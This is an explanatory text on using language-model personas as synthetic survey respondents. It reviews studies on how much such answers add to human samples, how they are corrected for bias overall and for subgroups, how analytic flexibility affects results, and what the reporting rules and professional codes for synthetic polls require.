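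Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 measures of Americans' health and opinions. They took about a dozen facts about each person, such as age, education and occupation, from census files covering more than three million people. On health, the best language model was GPT-5 mini, which raised the effective sample size by an average of 2.6%, compared with 12.2% for conventional machine-learning methods trained on earlier surveys. On opinions, the best was GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning, which raised it by 2.8%, compared with 7.5% for the conventional methods.

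Language models may still be useful when a question is too new for such training data to exist. GPT-5 mini predicted people's self-rated health about as well as a conventional method trained on 1,000 of their answers. It helped less with estimating relationships between variables. When Wei and Zhu estimated how sex, age, education and race were related to health, GPT-5 mini raised the effective sample size by less than 1%.

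*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared corrected and uncorrected estimates of Americans' daily calorie intake and their answers to two Pew questions. It used GPT-4o mini and small Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, with two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning. The average error was 35% to 86% without correction, depending on the method, and 3% to 5% with 100 human answers and the best weight.

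That improvement is weak evidence of the personas' value, because a plain average of the same 100 human answers would also have been unbiased. The best weights for the synthetic answers averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the corrected estimates relied mostly on human data. A better test is how much precision the synthetic answers added. They raised the effective sample size by up to 14% for calorie intake, using personas based on people's past answers, but by only 1% to 7% on average across the three questions. Giving the synthetic answers full weight reduced the effective sample size by 32% to 43%.

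Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning a model and correcting its answers. For calorie intake, bias was lowest when they used 20% of the human answers for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. Using more for fine-tuning increased the gain in precision from the synthetic answers, but it also increased the bias and the uncertainty about the result. They recommend keeping most of the human answers for correction, unless the aim is a model that can answer follow-up questions.

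If all 1,000 people have answered the question of interest, it is simpler to average their answers. Setting aside 200 for fine-tuning leaves 800 for correction, so the fine-tuned model's predictions must have a correlation of about 0.45 with people's answers to match the precision of that average. Fine-tuning makes more sense if the 200 answers come from an earlier survey or the researcher can reuse the model for many later questions.

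Better models should increase these gains, but only up to a point. Hullman and colleagues note that people often answer the same question differently when asked again, and no model can predict answers more consistently than people give them.

### Groups need their own correction

Correcting the overall average does not correct the averages of the groups within it. Suppose half of the clinics' patients are under 65 and half are older, in the survey as well as in the records. In both age groups, 57% of all personas and 55% of the surveyed patients' personas would use video. The patients themselves differ:

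| | Surveyed patients who would use video | Estimate after the overall correction | Estimate after the group's own correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 50% | 42% | 52% |
| 65 and over | 30% | 42% | 32% |
| Everyone | 40% | 42% | 42% |

The overall correction subtracts 15 points from both groups. This leaves the total right but hides a 20-point gap, so the clinics would plan too few in-person appointments for older patients. They need to calculate the correction separately for each group.

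Krsteski and colleagues saw a similar problem in their calorie estimates. After an overall correction, the error fell in six of the seven groups they examined but rose for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. For men, it fell from 13.9% to 8.7%.

Correcting the synthetic answers separately for each group requires enough real people in each group. With 100 older patients in the survey, the average of their answers alone has a margin of error of about nine points. With only eight deaf patients, the margin could be as much as 35 points. If the personas' answers had a correlation of 0.2 with those patients' answers, adding the personas would make the estimate about as precise as surveying 8.3 patients. Researchers are therefore least able to correct the answers for the groups they most hope to simulate, unless they deliberately recruit more people from those groups.

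The correction also leaves individual synthetic answers unchanged. If the clinics use the 10,000 personas' answers to choose which patients to invite to a video trial, those answers will be as biased as before.

### How many people a model is worth

When nobody has answered the exact question, a researcher can use human answers to similar questions to find out how far off the personas tend to be. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use such human answers to choose how many synthetic answers to count.

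Suppose 40% of people and 60% of personas would say yes to a question. A 95% confidence interval based on 23 typical synthetic answers runs from about 40% to 80%, which just includes the human figure. With 1,000 answers, it runs from 57% to 63% and excludes that figure. The method uses a set of questions with known human results to find the largest number of synthetic answers for which the intervals include nearly all of those results. It then applies that number to a new question of the same kind. Adjusted for the chosen interval width, the number also estimates how many human respondents would provide as much information as the model.

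The eight models tested were Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B. GPT-4o did best on American opinion questions, where its answers were about as informative as those of 58 people. On school maths questions, every model's answers were only as informative as those of about 20 pupils or fewer.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler definition and newer models. A model is worth *w* people if its average squared error across many questions equals that of *w* randomly chosen respondents. The researchers asked each model to estimate the percentage of a population that would choose each option, because simulating 16 individual personas was not consistently more accurate.

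On 961 questions from older surveys, the sixteen models' answers were worth between 6 and 23 people. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest at 23, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 21. On 250 poll questions asked after the models' training, the range was 7 to 49. Another country's real answer to the same question was worth 10 people, more than any of the five open models on the older surveys.

Combining models hardly helped, because they made similar mistakes. On the older surveys, all sixteen together were as informative as answers from 25 people. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

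To combine a model with a survey of *n* people, Bang and colleagues treat the model's estimate as *w* extra respondents:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{n\,\bar{Y} + w\,c}{n + w}$$

Here *c* is the model's estimate. On average, the result is as accurate as a survey of *n* + *w* people. This helps most when the survey is small, whereas prediction-powered inference increases the effective sample size by the same percentage at any size. But pooling doesn't remove the model's bias. Suppose the clinics surveyed 20 patients, 40% of whom would use video, and a model whose estimate counts as much as 23 people put the figure at 57%. The combined estimate would be 49%. If the true figure is 40%, the survey alone would have been more accurate. On the older surveys, the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and the clinics can't tell whether their question is one of these.

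Human data improved the models' estimates much more than adding more models did. On 246 questions from weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates alone were worth as much as the answers of 31 people. Adding the real results of three other questions from the same poll to its prompt raised this to 38.5 people, and giving it half of the poll raised it to 50.5. When pollsters had asked the same question within the previous five weeks, the old result alone was worth 286 people.

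Estimates for groups, such as women or Republicans, improved the most. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates for a group were initially as accurate as surveying 27 of its members, and as accurate as surveying 163 once the prompt included the result for the whole population. Most of the gain came from cancelling errors that the model made for both the group and the population. The other ten GPT and Claude models also improved, and all eleven showed improvement on two later polls that the researchers had set aside. These group results come from a single American pollster in the weeks around an election, when party and past vote predict many answers, so they may not carry over to older patients' views on video appointments.

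### A question nobody has been asked

Prediction-powered inference can't correct the answer to a question that no person has answered. The formula uses the average difference between people's answers and their personas' answers, which can't be estimated without human answers. If 57% of personas support a new policy, that result is equally consistent with 20% or 80% support among people.

The best a researcher can do is report a realistic amount of uncertainty. In *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, Tan and Zrnic (2026) widen the confidence interval according to how wrong the synthetic answers were on earlier questions. Suppose the 57% has a 95% interval of 56% to 58%, and the personas were off by no more than 15 points on 90% of the earlier questions. Adding 15 points on each side gives an interval of 41% to 73%. This wider interval should contain the true figure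 at least 85% of the time, because the original interval has a 5% chance of being wrong and the 15-point allowance has a 10% chance of being too small. This calculation leaves out small adjustments for the limited number of earlier questions.

One study tested widened intervals on a GPT model's synthetic answers about how warmly Americans feel toward various groups, using 33 comparisons from the previous wave of the survey. Intervals based only on the synthetic answers were too narrow and missed the real averages, while the widened intervals included them about as often as intended.

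The method assumes that the new question is exchangeable with the old ones, as if they were all random draws from the same pool. This is plausible when a survey repeats similar questions every few years, but much less so for a new treatment or policy, which researchers often ask about because it is unlike earlier ones. Verasight's synthetic sample, for example, was much less accurate on newer or less prominent questions than on familiar ones, so an interval based on its errors on the familiar questions would have been too narrow for the others.

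Tan and Zrnic show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the new question differs more from the old ones. But the clinics can't measure how much worse the personas are on a new question without asking some patients. If they ask a random sample of patients, they can use the ordinary correction instead.

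## Reporting rules, review and limits on use

Anyone who simulates the Ohio clinics' patients has to choose a model, a version, a temperature, a prompt and how much to tell the model about each patient. Two careful teams could make different choices and get different results. One team could also try many combinations and report only the one it likes best.

Cost discourages this when the respondents are people. At the $4.50 per interview that Verasight reported, twenty surveys of 1,000 people would cost $90,000. Zhou's simulated students cost at most 14 cents each, and at that price twenty runs of 1,000 personas would cost $2,800.

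Suppose two leaflets work equally well, and each combination of settings has an independent 5% chance of producing a significant difference between them. A team that tries 20 combinations has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of getting at least one false positive. The real figure could be lower, because runs of the same model share errors, or higher, because simulations often produce effects that people don't show.

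### How much the choices matter

Researchers call this freedom analytic flexibility. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured it by simulating the same 85 people in 252 ways. The people had filled in two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans. The simulations differed in four respects:

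- the model (GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini, o4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B or a 70B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1)
- the temperature or, for reasoning models, the amount of reasoning
- how much demographic information the model received
- whether it answered everything at once, one questionnaire at a time or one item at a time.

Among the real people, scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. Among the synthetic samples, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong positive relationship, a clear negative one or none. Even small changes in settings could alter the result. One set-up with GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a correlation of 0.24 at a temperature of 1, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

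The human sample had only 85 people, so its own correlation is uncertain. When Cummins repeatedly split the people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The typical synthetic sample differed from the human correlation by 0.26, which is hardly worse. But the synthetic samples that did best in this comparison used little or no demographic information, so they were barely simulating these particular people. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the range of results either, because the range was just as wide at a temperature of 0, where a model's answers change least.

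In a second, larger test, Cummins repeated the part of the Argyle study that examined how survey answers relate to each other. This test used 500 respondents and 66 combinations of settings with GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.3. In the original study, the pattern of relationships in GPT-3's answers had a correlation of 0.72 with the human pattern. In the 53 combinations that gave enough usable answers, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

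Researchers can't rely on the settings that worked best in an earlier study. GPT-3.5 Turbo with full profiles and a temperature of 1.5 performed best in the second test, but in the first it reproduced the correlation less accurately than about three quarters of the combinations tested. Newer models were not consistently better.

Even a short survey allows many choices. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh built a grid of 2,592 combinations across six models to study answers to three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies.

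### What preregistration and a fixed model version can do

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before seeing the results. Cummins recommends that the plan state what the synthetic sample is for, which human data it will be compared with and what counts as success. The researcher should also list the plausible settings in advance, run them all and publish a specification curve, which plots every result from lowest to highest. For the second test, the curve would include the 0.23 as well as the 0.84.

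A preregistered plan stops a team from quietly changing its measure of success, but the team can still run 50 setups in private and register the best one as its plan. Outsiders would have little to check, because a private run on a laptop leaves few records, while a human survey leaves invoices and interview dates. A team can address this problem by publishing its synthetic answers before anyone collects the human ones.

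Registering a set-up does not make it accurate. Cummins chose settings using half of the people in each study and tested them on the other half. In the first study, the best-performing settings were o4-mini with little reasoning, which produced a correlation of 0.169, almost the same as the human correlation of 0.165. In the other half, the same settings produced a correlation of −0.02, compared with 0.357 for people. In the second study, which had 250 people in each half, the score of the best-performing settings fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. The larger sample probably explains much of the difference, so a team choosing settings this way needs far more than 40 people.

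Fixing the model version prevents an update from changing the results halfway through a study. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* that answers can still vary, because software and hardware also introduce randomness. They suggest asking the model the same test questions at intervals to detect drift. Researchers who run an open model on their own computers have more control and don't lose access if the developer withdraws a version.

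A fixed model version also becomes outdated because, as Kutzner and colleagues note, the end of its training data limits which attitudes it can reflect. A health service that kept the same version for five years would get consistent answers, but they would reflect current public attitudes less and less well.

### Two checklists

Many studies don't say whom their personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 papers on personas published at leading AI conferences between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 43% targeted a "general population" and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. About half mentioned no demographic traits in the main text, and only three targeted a healthcare population.

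These figures describe AI research more than survey research. The largest group of papers (44%) was about personalization, such as adapting a chatbot to its user, and the search covered no social science journals. A representative sample matters less for a paper that uses personas to make dialogue more consistent than for one that estimates support for a law.

Batzner and colleagues make six recommendations:

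1. Define the task the personas are for.
2. Specify the population they represent.
3. Base them on real data where possible, and document how they were made.
4. Discuss whether the personas are representative and whether the experiment resembles real use.
5. Publish the full set of personas and the code.
6. Disclose funding and discuss how the researchers' own backgrounds may have shaped the work.

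None of the 63 papers discussed the researchers' backgrounds.

Kutzner and colleagues' checklist has twelve items. Researchers should report:

1. the behaviour or opinion they are studying, the population and the intended use
2. which kinds of agreement with people they claim
3. the source, size and date of the human data, and any correction based on it
4. the groups they decided in advance to examine
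5. how they built the personas, with the text given to the model, the number of answers per persona and the legal basis for using any personal data
6. the model, version, date of access, settings and answer format
7. results for each group, including the least accurate one
8. how widely answers vary within each group, compared with people's
9. whether the questions measure the same thing in every group
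10. evidence on behaviour, or a statement that there is none
11. how much two identical runs differ, if copies of one persona receive different treatments
12. who did the validation, their ties to the system's maker, and what they fixed before seeing results.

They regard items 1, 2 and 7 as the minimum for anyone to be able to assess a study.

The lists overlap on the population, the construction of personas and funding, but they reveal different failures. A team could follow all six of Batzner's recommendations without comparing any synthetic answers with human ones. It would need only a clear population, profiles from a census, an honest discussion, public code and a funding statement. A report that followed Kutzner's list would make that omission obvious, but that list doesn't include public code or the complete set of personas, which another team would need to rerun the study with different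 settings.

Neither list includes the number of combinations of settings the team tried and discarded, although Kutzner's last item comes close. Given Cummins's results, every report should include that number. Rothschild and colleagues advise against reporting how many AI "instances" produced the answers, because retries and batching make the count ambiguous and the answers aren't independent. Those are good reasons not to present 10,000 personas as a sample size of 10,000, but they don't justify leaving out the number of combinations tried.

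### Which rules bind researchers

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has the most specific professional rule, in a code of ethics that its members amended in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines respondents as human beings and states that silicon responses and digital twins are not research participants. Under the code, researchers should not describe AI-generated data as a "poll" or "survey". They must state that a sample was AI-generated, describe how they produced the answers and report the number of human responses, which is zero for a fully simulated study. They must also disclose the sponsor and the exact question wording.

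Heartland Forward's simulated maternal-health results came out about three months before the amendment. Under the amended rules, they could not have been called a poll, and leaving out the question wording would have been a breach. AAPOR's members pledge to follow the Code, and AAPOR expects other survey researchers to do the same, but the Code doesn't bind a simulation company or think tank that never joined. A member who carries out such a study must also correct a sponsor's factual misrepresentations, such as attributing personas' answers to "Americans", in a forum as similar as possible to the original.

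Rothschild and colleagues' AAPOR task force report is advisory. They consider synthetic responses the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, particularly beyond clearly labelled pretesting, pilot work and exploration. Their minimum disclosures cover what the AI did, how people checked it and how many humans answered. They list the model's name and version, its settings and the prompts only under "enhanced" disclosures, which they urge journals to require for publication. Any of those choices can change the result, so readers of a report that meets only the minimum can't judge how much the result depends on them.

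Market researchers have a broader code, which ESOMAR maintains with the International Chamber of Commerce. ESOMAR (2025) announced a revision, citing the growing use of synthetic data as one reason. ICC/ESOMAR reports that more than 60 associations in over 50 countries recognize the code, and stresses in its introduction the need to identify who commissions a project, who contributes to it and who is accountable for what. Identifying these roles is useful when a client, a simulation company and a model developer could each blame the others for a wrong result.

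Some rules that don't mention personas still apply to them. *IA's Code In Action*, guidance from the Insights Association, an American market research body, applies a general rule that researchers using new methods must ensure the underlying principles are "methodologically sound". It also recommends anonymizing people's data before giving it to an AI. A vendor could cite a match with published percentages as proof of soundness, though that is weak evidence. It is easier to establish whether someone has called a simulation a poll than whether the method behind it is sound.

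Ethics boards protect research participants, and a study that uses only personas has none. A board would have a clear reason to review a study that interviews people to create digital twins, because those people are participants. Rothschild and colleagues warn that boards, journals and privacy laws may impose their own reporting requirements. Ethics review centred on participants can more easily overlook patients who took no part in a simulated study but would be affected by its conclusions.

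AAPOR's Code covers opinion and survey research, so it doesn't settle whether a medicines regulator, or an agency that decides which treatments a health service pays for, would accept simulated patients' answers as evidence. A company would have to get the regulator's or agency's agreement before relying on those answers.

All these disclosure rules depend on honesty. FiftyPlusOne, for example, can keep synthetic polls out of its averages only if it knows that they are synthetic. In August 2026, AAPOR (2026) condemned an organization that had invented polls as a "short-term social experiment". At least one news outlet, some polling aggregators and a candidate had already shared them. The organization did not use personas, but an unlabelled simulation could spread in the same way.

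### Personas that decline to answer

Developers can also build limits into the persona. *PersonaCite* (Truss, 2026) describes an Adobe prototype that uses Gemini for conversation and GPT-4o for processing. It collects customers' own words, for example from social media, and groups them into personas. When someone asks a question, the system searches this material and instructs the model to use only what it finds. If it finds too little, the persona declines to answer. A summary afterwards links each claim to its source.

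Suppose the Ohio clinics built such a persona from patients' written complaints. It could answer a question about parking by citing the complaints that mention parking, but it should respond that it has no evidence when asked about video appointments, which nobody had mentioned. An ordinary persona would answer both questions fluently, and a manager couldn't tell which answer was invented. Kutzner and colleagues mention a similar principle, algorithmic humility, which holds that a system should recognize the limits of its competence and defer to people.

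Fourteen specialists in design, product management, user research and AI strategy tried the prototype over three months. They liked having sources and being told when evidence was missing, but still worried that the personas might subtly go beyond the material. Truss did not test whether the answers were correct, so the study shows what makes professionals trust a persona but not whether that trust is justified. A simple follow-up test could remove all the material on certain topics and count how often the persona declined to discuss them.

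Even an accurate citation shows only that someone made the remark. Ten complaints about parking don't show how many patients have trouble parking, and patients who gave up on the clinic may never have written, so the collection isn't a representative sample. Citations help most in exploratory work, where a researcher can read the original complaint and follow it up.

Truss also proposes a "provenance card" for each persona. It would list the sources and their dates, the model, the number of people and messages behind the persona, and the topics with little or no evidence. The number of people would be especially useful, because a persona based on six patients can sound like one based on 6,000.

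### How much human evidence each use needs

AAPOR's Code does not cover recommendations on research design, and AAPOR's task force sets no universal benchmarks. The closest thing to a published standard for human evidence is a framework proposed by Kutzner and colleagues, which has no official force. It requires evidence on behaviour for forecasts and for any study that allocates resources between groups. A synthetic survey used to decide which neighbourhoods get a clinic would therefore have to meet the standard for forecasts, even if its authors called it exploratory. If the personas fail for one group, a good result for the whole sample does not justify using them for that group.

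In the table, "published" means Kutzner and colleagues or the AAPOR task force state the requirement. "Inferred" means they give no specific rule for that field, so the requirement is based on their reasoning and on evidence from earlier studies. The exploratory rows are less strict than Kutzner's framework because people will check the result before anyone acts on it.

| Use | Example | Minimum human evidence | Basis |
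|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory, health | Finding unclear passages in a leaflet | Patients from the intended audience read the revised leaflet before its release | Inferred |
| Exploratory, education | Choosing draft test questions for a trial | Real students answer the chosen questions before any count towards a score | Inferred |
| Exploratory, policy | Testing a questionnaire | Experts review it or members of the public try it before the survey | Published: Rothschild and colleagues |
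| Substitutive, health | Comparing two leaflets | A calibration sample of patients for each leaflet and patient group, and a match with the known effects of earlier leaflets | Inferred |
| Substitutive, education | Comparing two explanations of fractions | Real students' answers after each explanation, at every level of ability compared, and a match with known effects of teaching | Inferred |
| Substitutive, policy | Comparing support for a law between groups | A calibration sample from each group, the same relationships between answers as among people, and a match with known experimental effects | Published: Kutzner and colleagues |
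| Predictive, health | Forecasting attendance at cancer screening | Attendance records for each patient group, which the personas predict at least as well as a demographic baseline and the same model without personas | Inferred |
| Predictive, education | Forecasting how much an AI tutor will help | Test results from real students who used a tutor, including a later test, which the simulation predicts at least as well as those two baselines | Inferred |
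| Predictive, policy | Forecasting the response to an electricity tariff | Meter readings for each type of household, which the personas predict at least as well as those two baselines | Published: Kutzner and colleagues |
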